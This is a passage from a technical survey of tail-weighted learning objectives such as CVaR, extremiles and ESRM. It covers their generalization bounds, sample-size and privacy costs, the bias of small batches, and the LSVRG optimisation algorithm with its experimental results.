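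They illustrate the aim with two routes. Route A always takes 30 minutes. Route B takes 20 minutes nine times out of ten and 60 minutes otherwise. Over the worst tenth of cases, the regret is 10 minutes for A and 30 for B, so A has the lower CVaR of regret, although B is 6 minutes faster on average. Suppose instead that B takes 40 minutes nine times out of ten and 5 minutes otherwise. B now has the lower CVaR of regret, because A takes 25 minutes longer than B on the rare fast trip. Yet B is slower than A on average, at 36.5 minutes, and in its worst case. A driver who wants to avoid late arrivals should therefore apply CVaR to travel time, not regret. Mandi and colleagues make the same distinction but prefer regret, since in portfolio choice protection against bad outcomes can mean giving up large gains.

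Mandi and colleagues tested the method on knapsack, portfolio, shortest-path and energy-aware scheduling problems. It substantially reduced tail regret where some options had much longer tails than others, and it did not worsen performance on standard problems. For the first three kinds of problem, they built data in which the solution with the lowest average regret differs from the one with the lowest tail regret. The gains therefore show that the method finds the solution with the lowest tail regret when the two differ, with somewhat higher average regret, but not how often they differ in practice.

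### What the hard cut-off discards

An example whose loss is below the threshold gives no gradient, so training neither improves the model's prediction for it nor keeps that prediction from getting worse. Löhr and colleagues show how this distorts predictions. With true class probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and a threshold fixed at 0.5, the optimal prediction for the likely class is 0.61. At a prediction of 0.8, the loss on that class is 0.22. Lowering the prediction until this loss reaches 0.5 reduces the loss on the rare class without increasing the likely class's contribution to the objective. They prove that, under mild conditions, the true probabilities are never optimal when some classes have losses above the threshold and others below it.

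The cut-off causes only part of this distortion. The extremile with r = 2 gives every loss some weight, and it would still lower the prediction in this example from 0.8 to 0.64. But under the extremile, any increase in the smaller loss raises the objective, whereas under CVaR an increase has no effect until the loss reaches the threshold.

Whether ignoring the small losses matters depends on how the model is used. Fan and colleagues regard the cut-off as an advantage, because a classifier that only has to predict the right class gains nothing from higher confidence on easy examples. But if a doctor reads the output as a probability of disease, the small losses need to count as well.

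One remedy is to soften the cut-off. Mandi and colleagues add an entropy term to the maximum form that penalises weightings far from uniform, so low-regret cases keep some influence on training. For the five losses of model A, CVaR at α = 0.4 has the weights 0, 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.5. Subtracting the relative entropy to uniform weights, with a coefficient of 1, changes them to about 0.09, 0.10, 0.12, 0.18 and 0.50. Most of the weight on the second-largest loss moves to the three smallest.

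Too much smoothing brings the objective back to the average loss. Curi and colleagues also tested a smoothed version of the threshold formula, choosing the amount of smoothing by validation accuracy. On Phoneme, its CVaR was 2.56, hardly better than ERM's 2.63.

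## How many examples a tail-weighted objective needs

Curi and colleagues trained their linear classifiers with α = 0.01. One of their data sets, Phoneme, has only 5,404 examples, so at any point in training the objective depended on at most about 54 of them. A model can have small losses on 54 examples by luck, but its users care about its spectral risk on new data. Several theorems bound how far a model's spectral risk on the training set can differ from its spectral risk on new data from the same source.

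For a fixed model, let Q(t) be the loss at relative rank t among all the examples the source could produce, so 1 per cent of them have a loss above Q(0.99). The true spectral risk is the integral of s(t)Q(t) from 0 to 1. The training spectral risk estimates it from n independent examples.

### A bound based on the largest weight

Mehta and colleagues proved that the expected squared error of this estimate is at most

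4 (max s)² (p/(p−2))² E[|ℓ|^p]^(2/p) / n

for any p above 2 for which the average of |ℓ|^p is finite. This moment condition requires very large losses to be rare, but it allows losses without an upper limit, such as the squared and logistic losses.

The proof replaces s(t) with its maximum at every rank. The error is then at most max s times the area between the training and true quantile curves. That area is the same as the one between the two distribution functions, which give the share of losses at or below each level. If the true share is F, the share in a sample of n examples has a standard deviation of √(F(1−F)/n), so the expected area shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

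The bound depends on the spectrum only through its maximum. The table leaves out the loss-dependent factors, which are the same in every row.

| Objective | max s | (max s)/√n for n = 10,000 | n at which (max s)/√n = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| ESRM, ρ = 1 | 1.58 | 0.016 | 25,000 |
| Extremile, r = 2 | 2 | 0.02 | 40,000 |
| CVaR, α = 0.4 | 2.5 | 0.025 | 62,500 |
| CVaR, α = 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 100,000,000 |

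The value of max s is r for the extremile and 1/α for CVaR. Mild spectra therefore need little extra data, but CVaR at α = 0.01 appears to need 10,000 times as much data as the mean. If all losses lie between 0 and 1, the bound on the typical error is 2(max s)/√n. For CVaR at α = 0.01 with n = 10,000, the bound is 2, which is useless because two numbers between 0 and 1 never differ by more than 1.

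### Why about αn examples count

For CVaR, the first step of the proof makes the bound looser than necessary, because it multiplies errors in the lower 99 per cent of the losses by 100 even though those losses have zero weight.

The threshold formula from the previous section gives a better bound. In that formula, CVaR is λ plus 1/α times the average of (ℓ − λ)₊. At the best λ, at most a fraction α of the averaged terms are positive. If the losses lie between 0 and B, the standard deviation of the average is therefore at most B√(α/n), and dividing by α gives B/√(αn). With n = 10,000 and α = 0.01, the bound is 0.1B, the same as for an ordinary average over 100 examples.

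Suppose a model has a loss of 1 on 0.5 per cent of all examples and a loss of 0 on the rest. Half of the worst 1 per cent of examples then have a loss of 1, so the true CVaR is 0.5. A training set of 10,000 examples contains 50 with a loss of 1, give or take 7, so the training CVaR is 0.5, give or take 0.07.

Mansouri (2026), in *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning*, proved that for bounded losses and a finite set of candidate models, no method can improve on this dependence on αn by more than a constant factor. The proof embeds an ordinary learning problem in a CVaR problem. Each of the n examples is active with probability α, and an inactive example has a loss of zero under every model. The active examples then make up the worst fraction α of the losses, so CVaR equals their average loss. A method that beat this limit with n such examples would also beat the known limit for solving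 the ordinary problem with about αn examples. Mansouri calls αn the effective tail sample size.

Other spectra are mixtures of CVaRs, so the same reasoning applies to them. Averaging 1/√α over the mixture gives an error proportional to 1.33/√n for the extremile with r = 2 and 8.9/√n for r = 100. The first bound gives 2/√n and 100/√n, respectively. An extremile with r = 100 therefore needs about 80 times as many examples as the mean for the same error, rather than the 10,000 times implied by the first bound.

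Mhammedi, Guedj and Williamson (2020), in *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk*, credit Brown (2007) with the first deviation bounds for CVaR and Wang and Gao (2010) with correcting the bounds' dependence on α. Both results apply to a single fixed random variable. Mhammedi and colleagues extended them to learning, for losses between 0 and 1. The learner outputs a probability distribution over models, and a complexity term K measures how far training has moved this distribution from one fixed in advance. The main error term is of order √(C·K/(αn)), where C is the training CVaR, so the guarantee is tighter when the model does well on its worst training examples.

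The formula has explicit constants. For α = 0.01, a training CVaR of 0.1, 95 per cent confidence and a model fixed before anyone saw the data, 10,000 examples guarantee only that the true CVaR is below 0.70. A million examples lower that bound to 0.13.

### Choosing the model after seeing the data

Most of the calculations so far concern a model fixed in advance, but training selects a model because its losses on the training examples are small. Suppose that each of a thousand models has a loss of 1 on its own random 0.5 per cent of examples and 0 on the rest. Every model has a true CVaR of 0.5 at α = 0.01, but with 10,000 training examples the lowest of the thousand training CVaRs will be about 0.3. An algorithm that minimises training CVaR will select the model with that value, which is far below the model's true CVaR.

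Uniform convergence deals with this problem by bounding the largest gap between training risk and true risk across all the models. If no gap exceeds g, the selected model's true risk is at most g above its training risk. Its training risk is no higher than the best model's, which is at most g above the best model's true risk. The selected model's true risk is therefore at most 2g above the best model's. For M candidate models with losses between 0 and B, Mansouri showed that the expected value of g is of order B√(log(2M)/(αn)). For a thousand models, n = 10,000 and α = 0.01, this is about 0.28B, ignoring constant factors. Adding more models increases the bound only modestly, because it depends on M only through the logarithm.

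Classes such as all linear models are infinite, so they need another measure of size. Uniform convergence is also harder to prove for them when losses are ranked. Standard proofs rely on an average being a sum of independent terms, but in a spectral risk each example's weight depends on the losses of all the others. In *Uniform Convergence of Rank-weighted Learning*, Khim, Leqi and colleagues (2020) proved uniform convergence for spectral risks when losses lie between 0 and B and the model class has a finite VC dimension in the following sense. Consider the yes-or-no questions "is this model's loss on this example at most t?" for all models and all values of t. The VC dimension is the largest number of examples for which these questions can produce every pattern of answers. For logistic regression with d features, it is at most d + 2.

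Under these assumptions, Khim and colleagues proved that the largest gap shrinks at the usual rate of n^(−1/2) if s is Lipschitz, meaning its slope is bounded. The ESRM and the extremile with r ≥ 2 meet this condition. CVaR does not, because its density jumps from 0 to 1/α, and a small error in an example's rank can move it across the jump. For such spectra their proof gives n^(−1/4) at best, so halving the error takes 16 times as much data instead of four.

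They suspected that the slow rate was an artefact of the proof and tested this on simulated logistic and linear regression with a single parameter. For sample sizes from 20 to 22,100, they measured the largest gap between estimated and true risk over a grid of models. CVaR with α = 0.1 converged about as fast as the Lipschitz objectives. They estimated each true risk from 20,000 simulated examples, so at the largest sample sizes the reference values were no more precise than the estimates compared with them. The results at smaller sizes still support their suspicion, but only for a 10 per cent tail, not the 1 per cent tail in the example above.

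Leqi, Huang and colleagues (2022) removed the slow rate in *Supervised Learning with General Risk Functionals* by using a different formula for the risk. For non-negative losses, a spectral risk is the integral, over all loss levels x, of g(share of losses above x), where g(u) is the total weight on the worst share u. For CVaR, g(u) is u/α up to u = α and 1 beyond. For the five losses of model A (0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 2.5) and α = 0.4, g is 1 for levels up to 0.8 and 0.5 between 0.8 and 2.5, which gives 0.8 + 0.5 × 1.7 = 1.65, as before. The density of CVaR has a jump, but g has only a kink. Its slope never exceeds 1/α, so an error in the estimated share of losses above x can grow by a factor of at most 1/α.

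These shares must be estimated accurately for every model and every loss level at once. Leqi and colleagues proved that the estimation error shrinks at a rate of √(log M/n) for M models, with similar results for infinite classes of finite VC dimension. For bounded losses, the gap for CVaR is then of order √(log M)/(α√n). This has the right dependence on n but is larger than Mansouri's bound by a factor of about 1/√α, or 10 at α = 0.01. However, it holds for a wide range of risk measures simultaneously, so a practitioner can train on one spectrum and evaluate the model at many tail fractions without a separate guarantee for each.

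Leqi and colleagues illustrated this with five pretrained image classifiers, all about 69 to 70 per cent accurate on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The average loss was 1.83 for Inception and 1.25 for ResNet-18. Adding half the variance of the loss raised these figures to 14.4 and 5.4. The comparison shows that classifiers with similar accuracy can differ widely on such measures, but the theorem does not strictly cover it, because the cross-entropy loss they used has no upper limit.

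A poor model can also have a small gap between training and true risk. In another of their examples, logistic regression trained on the worst 5 per cent of the losses gave every point a probability close to one half, like the threshold-trained classifiers in the previous section. Predicting exactly one half would give the same loss on every example, seen or unseen, and therefore no gap.

### Losses without an upper limit

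Holland and Haress (2022), in *Spectral risk-based learning using unbounded losses*, replaced the upper limit on the losses with the much weaker condition of finite variance. They assume a convex loss, a bounded parameter set and a Lipschitz spectrum, and the last of these again excludes CVaR. Their guarantee applies only to one derivative-free learning procedure, not to whichever model minimises the training spectral risk. In their experiments, an efficient version of the procedure balanced spectral risk and classification error better than standard methods did.

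For CVaR, Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, analysed the model with the lowest training CVaR itself. They require only that the average of ℓ^p is finite for some p between 1 and 2, so even the variance may be infinite. For a model class of dimension d, in a sense similar to the VC dimension, the selected model's excess CVaR is of order

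(1/α) · (d log n / n)^((p−1)/p).

At p = 2 this is proportional to 1/(α√n), apart from the logarithm. At p = 1.5 the exponent is 1/3, so halving the error takes eight times as much data. Mulumudi and colleagues also proved a lower bound with the same factor 1/α, so no learning method can remove that factor under these assumptions.

This is consistent with the sharper rate of 1/√(αn), which holds the maximum loss fixed rather than the average squared loss. A limit on the average squared loss still allows the tail losses to grow as the tail shrinks. For example, losses of 10 on 1 per cent of the examples and 0 on the rest have an average square of 1. For losses of up to 10, the sharper bound is 10/√(αn), which equals 1 for n = 10,000 and α = 0.01, the same as 1/(α√n). The scale in the first table is therefore too pessimistic when a modest upper limit on the losses is known, and about right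 when only their variance is known.

Mulumudi and colleagues also found that a single observation can change which model has the lower training CVaR, even when one model is clearly better on the true distribution. The probability of this falls only as a power of n. The average seems to have the same weakness to a lesser degree, though they present it as a disadvantage of CVaR. With n = 10,000 and α = 0.01, one extra loss that exceeds the threshold by 10 raises the training CVaR by about 0.1. A single loss would have to be about 1,000 to raise the average by the same amount.

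These results extend to data in which neighbouring examples depend on each other, such as daily measurements, if the dependence decays exponentially with the distance between examples. The effective number of examples is then of order n/log n instead of n, and a matching lower bound shows that this reduction is unavoidable.

### The additional cost of privacy

CVaR training relies on a few unusual records, which may be the ones that most need privacy protection. In medicine, the largest losses may belong to patients with rare diseases. An algorithm is ε-differentially private if replacing one record changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy. The usual method is to add random noise in proportion to the largest effect that one record can have on the result.

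For losses between 0 and B, replacing one record changes the average by at most B/n but can change CVaR by B/(αn). Mansouri proved that the best private estimate of a model's CVaR has an error of order

B · (1/√(αn) + 1/(εαn)),

for ε up to 1, and never more than B. The first term is the ordinary sampling error and the second is the cost of privacy. With n = 10,000, B = 1 and α = 0.01, the terms are as follows, before constants.

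| | Sampling error | Privacy, ε = 1 | Privacy, ε = 0.1 | Privacy, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| CVaR, α = 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |

At ε = 0.1, privacy adds almost no error to the estimate of the mean, but it adds as much error to the estimate of CVaR as sampling does. At ε = 0.01, the private estimate of CVaR is useless. The lower bound holds even when the threshold is known, so the difficulty comes from averaging the tail losses privately, not from finding where the tail begins.

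Choosing among M models privately multiplies the privacy term by log(2M). The algorithm that achieves this picks a model at random, with a probability that falls exponentially as its training CVaR rises. For convex losses and a model with d parameters, the privacy term is proportional to √d/(εαn), ignoring logarithmic factors and the scale of the losses. With 10,000 parameters, ε = 1 and αn = 100, this ratio is 1. Private CVaR training of even a moderately large linear model therefore needs a much larger data set or a less extreme tail.

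### From close values to close slopes

Uniform convergence compares values of the objective, but training a neural network usually leads only to a stationary point, where no small step gives a noticeable improvement. Two functions can have nearly equal values everywhere but very different stationary points. For example, adding a ripple 0.001 high and 0.001 wide to a smooth slope hardly changes the function's values but can create a valley where an algorithm gets stuck.

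*Convergence of empirical subgradients for optimal transport-based objectives* rules this out for a broad class of spectral risks when n is large enough. The spectrum must be bounded and non-decreasing, as it is for CVaR. The loss must have continuous gradients in the parameters but need not be convex. The loss and its gradient can be unbounded, provided a moment of order slightly above one is finite. Within any closed and bounded set of parameters, every subgradient of the training objective then comes arbitrarily close to a subgradient of the true objective at a nearby point, so every stationary point of the training objective is close to a stationary point of the true one.

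The theorem gives no convergence rate, so a practitioner cannot use it to judge whether 10,000 examples are enough. It also excludes non-smooth models, such as ReLU networks. The smoothness condition may be hard to drop, since the paper constructs simple transport problems with non-smooth costs and models in which the sampled objective keeps developing a false local minimum. Even a stationary point of the true objective may be a poor model.

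### When the new data come from a different source

For large networks, the bounds based on VC dimension are usually too weak to be useful. A network that fits every training example exactly also has a training spectral risk near zero under every spectrum. A more serious limitation, for models of any size, is that all these theorems assume the training data and the new data come from the same source. Mulumudi and colleagues allow examples to depend on each other, but they still require that the source not change over time.

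If a hospital replaces its X-ray scanner, a guarantee based on images from the old scanner no longer applies, and more images from the old scanner would not restore it. A low CVaR limits the average loss on any group that makes up at least a share α of the original source, even if nobody recorded who belongs to it, so a spectral risk protects against some reweightings of the data. But images from the new scanner are not a reweighting of the old ones, and the model's losses on them can be much larger than any loss in the training set.

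## LSVRG: correcting the bias of small batches

The guarantees in the previous section mostly concern a model with a low spectral risk on the training set, though an algorithm has to find that model first. Most large models are trained on a few examples at a time, but an example's weight in a spectral risk depends on its rank among all n losses. Mehta and colleagues showed that training on small batches therefore minimises the wrong objective. At the AISTATS conference in 2023, they presented LSVRG, an algorithm that sorts the whole training set only occasionally. It adapts SVRG (stochastic variance-reduced gradient), which Johnson and Zhang published in 2013 for ERM.

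### The exact gradient and its cost

The exact method from the first section (compute all n losses, sort them and differentiate their weighted sum) takes four lines of code in PyTorch, a common library for training models. The code treats the weights as constants, so it does not have to differentiate the sorting. For the five losses of model A (0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 2.5) and CVaR with α = 0.4, the computed gradient is half the gradient of the fourth loss plus half the gradient of the fifth.

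Sorting n numbers takes about n log n elementary operations, far less work than running the model on n examples and computing the gradients. With 20,000 training examples, one exact step needs as many gradients as about 312 steps of SGD with batches of 64.

Sampling one example per step saves only a modest amount of computation. This method sorts all the losses, draws one example with probability equal to its weight, and uses only that example's gradient, which on average equals the exact gradient. The algorithm still has to compute all n losses to find the ranks, and computing a gradient by automatic differentiation takes only a small multiple of the work of computing the loss. Mehta and colleagues count the computation per step as essentially the same as for the full recipe.

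### What small batches minimise

The usual workaround treats each batch as a small training set. The algorithm draws m examples, divides the density s(t) into m weights instead of n, sorts the batch's losses and takes a gradient step on their weighted sum. The table shows the average of this sum over all possible batches, using the five losses of model A and CVaR with α = 0.4.

| Batch size | Weights within the batch | Average over all batches |
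|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 1.34 |
| 3 | 0, 0.17, 0.83 | 1.56 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0.375, 0.625 | 1.59 |
| 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.65 |

In a batch of one, the only loss gets all the weight under any spectrum, so the algorithm is ordinary SGD on the mean. In a batch of two, all the weight falls on the larger loss. Of the ten possible pairs, four have 2.5 as the larger loss, three have 0.8, two have 0.4 and one has 0.2, so the average over all pairs is 1.34. Only a batch that contains the whole training set gives the true CVaR of 1.65.

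Taking more steps does not remove this error. The average over batches is itself a spectral risk, with a flatter spectrum than the intended one, and SGD converges to the minimum of that average. For batches of two, its weights on the five ranked losses are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Ordered SGD minimises the same objective when it keeps the larger loss from each batch of two. Kawaguchi and Lu accept such an objective as the goal of training, whereas Mehta and colleagues treat its difference from the intended one as a bias. This difference can change which model is ranked better. With batches of one, model A has a lower objective value than model B, although B has the lower CVaR.

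To bound the damage, Mehta and colleagues assumed convex losses whose gradients are never longer than a constant G. They also added the penalty (μ/2)‖w‖² to the objective, which keeps the parameters small. In the first version of the paper, from December 2022, Mehta and colleagues proved that SGD ends up above the minimum by at most

2CB(n−m)/n

on average, plus a term that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T over T steps. C is the largest difference between the density s(t) and 1, the density of the mean. It is 0 for the mean, 0.58 for the ESRM with ρ = 1, 1 for both the extremile with r = 2 and CVaR at α = 0.5, and 99 for CVaR at α = 0.01. B is the largest difference between the highest and lowest training loss at any parameters within a distance G/μ of zero, a region that SGD never leaves. The factor 2 allows for the bias to make the model that SGD finds look better than it is and the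 best model look worse.

This bound hardly depends on the batch size when n is large. With 20,000 examples, going from batches of one to batches of 64 lowers (n−m)/n only from 0.99995 to 0.997. The published version replaced the bound with

2√2 · C · B′ · √((n−m)/(m(n−1))),

where B′ is the largest absolute loss in the same region. For small batches this falls in proportion to 1/√m, so a batch four times as large halves it. With n = 20,000 and m = 64 it equals 0.35CB′, compared with 1.99CB for the earlier bound.

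The actual bias can be much smaller than either bound. Suppose the losses on a very large training set follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. Batches of 64 then underestimate CVaR by only 0.5 per cent at α = 0.5 (1.685 instead of 1.693), but by 15 per cent at α = 0.01 (4.74 instead of 5.61). An engineer who trains on a mild spectrum with reasonably large batches may therefore not need to correct the bias, unless the model has to be very close to the optimum.

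### Frozen ranks and corrected steps

SGD has a second problem, which also affects ERM. At the optimum, the weighted gradients of the examples add up to zero, but the individual gradients are not zero, so a step based on only a few of them moves the parameters away from the optimum. SGD can suppress this noise only by taking smaller and smaller steps, which makes it slow.

LSVRG addresses both problems with the following loop:

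1. Compute all n losses at the current parameters w and sort them. Give each example i the weight λᵢ that the spectrum assigns to its rank, and keep these weights fixed until the next sort.
2. Store the current parameters as a checkpoint w̄, together with the full weighted gradient at that point, ḡ = Σ λᵢ∇ℓᵢ(w̄).
3. Draw one example i uniformly at random and compute the direction v = nλᵢ∇ℓᵢ(w) − nλᵢ∇ℓᵢ(w̄) + ḡ.
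4. Move w a small step against v + μw, where μw is the gradient of the penalty.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until N steps have passed since the last sort, then return to step 1.

The factor n in step 3 compensates for drawing each example with probability 1/n. Averaged over the draws, the first term is the weighted gradient at w and the second and third terms cancel, so the direction is correct on average for the frozen weights. The second and third terms remove most of the noise because the difference between an example's gradient at w and its gradient at the checkpoint is small, whichever example the algorithm draws.

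Suppose a model with a single parameter w predicts the number w for three examples whose true values are 0, 1 and 5. The loss is half the squared error, the spectrum is that of the extremile with r = 2, and there is no penalty on w. At the checkpoint w̄ = 2 the losses are 2, 0.5 and 4.5, so the frozen weights are 3/9, 1/9 and 5/9, and ḡ is −0.89. Suppose w has since moved to 2.1. The first term alone gives a direction of 2.10, 0.37 or −4.83, depending on which example is sampled. The corrected direction is −0.79, −0.86 or −0.72. Both sets average −0.79, but only the corrected direction moves w the right way for all three examples.

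Some bias remains because the weights reflect the ranking at the last sort, not at the current parameters. On their conference poster, Mehta and colleagues describe the direction as "still biased, but asymptotically unbiased". If the ranking stops changing as training approaches the optimum, the frozen weights become correct.

Each step needs two gradients, the same number as SGD with batches of two, and each sort adds a full pass through the data. The algorithm also has to store the checkpoint and its gradient. Mehta and colleagues' practical version sorts once per epoch, after every n steps. They also tested a variant that draws the example in place i of the ranking with probability σᵢ. The weights then determine how often an example is drawn, so its gradient no longer needs the factor nλᵢ.

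### Smoothing the weights

The ranking does not always settle. In the three-value example, the spectral risk has its minimum at w = 2.5, where the losses on 0 and 5 tie. Just below 2.5, the loss on 5 is the largest, and the objective with those weights frozen has its minimum at 2.89. Just above 2.5, the loss on 0 is the largest, and the frozen objective has its minimum at 1.78. An algorithm that solved each frozen problem completely would alternate between 2.89 and 1.78 forever. Sorting more often or taking smaller steps makes the jumps smaller, but the weights of the two examples still switch abruptly at the tie.

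For their convergence proof, Mehta and colleagues therefore made the weights change gradually. The smoothed version uses the point q of the permutahedron that maximises

Σ qᵢℓᵢ − (ν/2)‖q − 1/n‖²

The first term alone would give back the sorted weights. The second penalizes the squared distance between q and equal weights, and the shift cost ν sets the penalty's strength.

The spectrum (0, 0, 1) puts all the weight on the largest of three losses. For losses of 1, 1.2 and 1.8, the weights stay at 0, 0 and 1 up to ν = 0.6. At ν = 1 they are 0, 0.2 and 0.8, and at ν = 2 they are about 0.17, 0.27 and 0.57. As ν grows further, they approach one third each. If the two largest losses were 1.79 and 1.80, ν = 1 would give them weights of 0.495 and 0.505, so a small change that reversed their order would barely change the weights.

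For a general spectrum, the pool adjacent violators algorithm computes the smoothed weights. It calculates ℓ₍ᵢ₎/ν − σᵢ for each of the sorted losses, then goes through these values from the smallest loss to the largest. Whenever a value is not larger than the one before it, the algorithm pools the two, replacing both with their average. If the average is not larger than the preceding value, it pools that one too. Each example's weight is ℓ₍ᵢ₎/ν minus its final value. The table shows the calculation for model A under CVaR with α = 0.4 and ν = 1.

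| Sorted loss | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weight σᵢ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Loss minus σᵢ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| After pooling | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 2.0 |
| Smoothed weight | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.5 |

Only the third and fourth values are out of order, so only these two examples exchange weight. Under the extremile with r = 2, the values are 0.06, 0.08, 0.20, 0.52 and 2.14. These are already in increasing order, so the algorithm pools nothing and the weights stay the same. Smoothing changes the weights of neighbouring examples only if the gap between their losses is small compared with ν times the difference between their weights, so it has the most effect at CVaR's hard cut-off.

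Each pooling reduces the number of groups by one, so at most n−1 can occur, and sorting remains the slowest step. Mehta and colleagues also describe a version of the algorithm for the relative-entropy penalty, which Mandi and colleagues used to soften CVaR. The two penalties gave similar results when the squared penalty's coefficient was n times as large. With ν = 5, the squared penalty gives the five losses of model A weights of 0.07, 0.09, 0.13, 0.21 and 0.50, close to those from the entropy penalty with a coefficient of 1.

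In the three-value example, ν = 28 is enough to stop the jumps. An algorithm that fully solves each frozen problem then converges to w = 2.21, the minimum of the smoothed objective. This lies between the ERM solution at 2 and the true minimum at 2.5. The spectral risk is 3.22 at w = 2, 3.06 at 2.21 and 2.90 at 2.5, so smoothing loses about half of the possible improvement over ERM.

### What the convergence theorem requires

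Mehta and colleagues proved that the smoothed version of LSVRG converges linearly, meaning that the distance to the optimum shrinks by a constant factor per fixed number of steps. Here the expected distance halves, or better, between one sort and the next. The losses must be convex, with gradients no longer than G that change at a rate of at most L, and the shift cost must satisfy

ν ≥ 4nG²/μ.

The proof shows that one round of the algorithm at least halves the distance to the optimum of the smoothed objective. Suppose this distance is D at the start of the round. Each of the n losses then differs from its value at the optimum by at most GD, so the vector of smoothed weights differs from its value there by at most √n·GD/ν. An error in the weights shifts the minimum of the frozen objective by at most √n·G/μ times the size of the error, so this minimum is within nG²D/(μν) of the optimum. The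 condition on ν makes this bound at most D/4. The parameters therefore start the round within 5D/4 of the frozen minimum, and the corrected steps reduce that distance to a fifth of its value, which is at most D/4. The new distance to the optimum is at most D/4 + D/4 = D/2.

The number of gradients needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to n + κ, where κ = nσₙL/μ + 1. Here nσₙ is roughly max s, the largest value of the density, so a more extreme spectrum slows training as well as requiring more data. For the mean, n + κ is the usual scaling for SVRG, so a mild spectrum doesn't require many more gradients than ERM.

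The theorem's main weakness is its condition on ν. In the main experiments μ was 1/n, so the theorem requires ν ≥ 4n²G². For the concrete dataset, which has 824 training examples, this minimum is about 2.7 million even if G is only 1. An example whose loss is 1 above the average then gets a weight only 0.03 per cent above 1/n, so the smoothed objective is almost the same as ERM. Mehta and colleagues also bound the error that smoothing adds to the original objective. For the extremile with r = 2 and this ν, the bound is about 549, whereas the average loss of an untrained model on these data is about 0.5.

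The theorem therefore gives little indication of how well the practical algorithm minimises a spectral risk. The gradient of the squared loss used in the regression experiments is also unbounded unless the parameters stay within a bounded region. A later algorithm, Prospect, converges linearly for any positive ν.

Mehta and colleagues tested smoothing with ν set to n/1000, which is 0.824 for the concrete data and more than three million times smaller than the theorem requires. The training curves mostly matched those of LSVRG without smoothing. Mehta and colleagues suggested that the kinks matter little because usually no two losses are equal at the optimum, which makes the objective smooth nearby. In later experiments, LSVRG missed the optimum in some cases, so this explanation does not hold everywhere.

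### Training curves on four small data sets

Mehta and colleagues trained linear models on six supervised tasks. (The clustering experiments in the same paper give less weight to large losses and belong with the methods for outliers.)

| Data set | Features | Training examples | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 10 | 800 | 200 |
| Yacht | 6 | 244 | 62 |
| Energy | 8 | 614 | 154 |
| Concrete | 8 | 824 | 206 |
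| iWildCam (photographs) | 157 | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| Emotion (tweets) | 45 | 8,000 | 2,000 |

The first four are regression tasks with the squared loss. The objectives were the mean, CVaR at α = 0.5, the extremile with r = 2 and the ESRM with ρ = 1. The experiments compared LSVRG without smoothing to SGD and stochastic regularised dual averaging (SRDA), which bases each step on the average of all past gradients. SGD and SRDA used batches of 64. Each method used whichever of nine learning rates gave the lowest training objective over five runs. The measure of progress was the suboptimality gap, which is the objective value minus its minimum, divided by the same difference at the start of training.

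LSVRG converged linearly for the mean, the extremile and the ESRM, while SGD and SRDA converged sublinearly, with ever smaller relative gains. In the running-time comparison, LSVRG reached a gap about ten times smaller than the other methods on the yacht data and up to about 10,000 times smaller on the concrete data. The methods ranked the same when Mehta and colleagues made the parameter penalty ten times stronger or weaker.

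Correcting the bias explains only part of this advantage. LSVRG also beat SGD on the mean, which small batches estimate without bias, so much of the gain must come from reducing noise. However, SGD and SRDA ran about 100 times faster in wall-clock time, probably in large part because LSVRG handles one example per step and cannot process 64 at once. SGD may be the better choice for a model that only needs to be within a few per cent of the optimum.

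The exception was CVaR, under which LSVRG converged only sublinearly at α = 0.5, like SGD, and was slower than both rivals at α = 0.25. On the simulated data, the ranking of the losses soon settled under the other three objectives but was still changing after 64 epochs under CVaR. Mehta and colleagues attribute this to the jump in the CVaR spectrum. With 800 examples and α = 0.5, two examples that swap places at the cut-off also swap weights of 0 and 0.0025. Under the extremile with r = 2, neighbouring weights differ by only 0.000003, so sorting two neighbours in the wrong order has almost no effect on the gradient.

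### Which spectra lowered the test losses

A smaller training objective is useful only if the resulting model does better on new data. Mehta and colleagues sorted each model's test losses and compared them, rank by rank, with the ERM model's. On the regression tasks, the median losses were similar, but the models trained on the extremile and the ESRM had clearly lower losses than the ERM model across the worst tenth. The extremile gave the larger improvement. The same was true of milder and stronger versions of both objectives.

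CVaR at α = 0.5 is meant to reduce large losses, but it generally failed to do so on the test sets, and on the energy data it did substantially worse than ERM. This may be because the objective ignores half of the training examples at any time, or because it is hard to minimise. The test sets are also small. The worst tenth is about six examples in the yacht data and 21 in the concrete data, so a few unusual cases could change the result.

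iWildCam is a larger test. It contains photographs from automatic cameras in the wild, with large differences in lighting, camera angle and background, and the task is to identify the animal. Mehta and colleagues took 20,000 training images from classes with at least 100 examples and left out empty scenes. They passed the images through a ResNet50, a network already trained on ImageNet, and kept its parameters frozen. After compressing its output to 157 features per image, they trained only a linear layer with the logistic loss. This keeps the problem convex, so the experiment does not show how LSVRG behaves when it trains a whole network.

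SGD and SRDA again failed to reach the minimum. LSVRG did better, but Mehta and colleagues had to sort every 100 steps instead of once per epoch, because the frozen ranking became too inaccurate over 20,000 steps. Each round takes 20,000 gradients for the checkpoint and 200 for the steps, so about 99 per cent of the gradients are computed in full passes through the data. The paper plots progress against the number of gradients, which makes the comparison with SGD fair. Even so, LSVRG at this size is close to full-batch training with some steps in between that need little computation, and the computation per round grows with the training set.

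On the 5,000 test images, the median loss was again similar for all the objectives, but ERM had much larger losses above the median. CVaR reduced losses only beyond the 95th percentile, on about the worst 250 images, and was generally worse than ERM elsewhere. The extremile and the ESRM, which give every training example some weight, were better than ERM across most of the distribution. The comparison covers loss, not accuracy, so it does not show whether these models identified more animals correctly.

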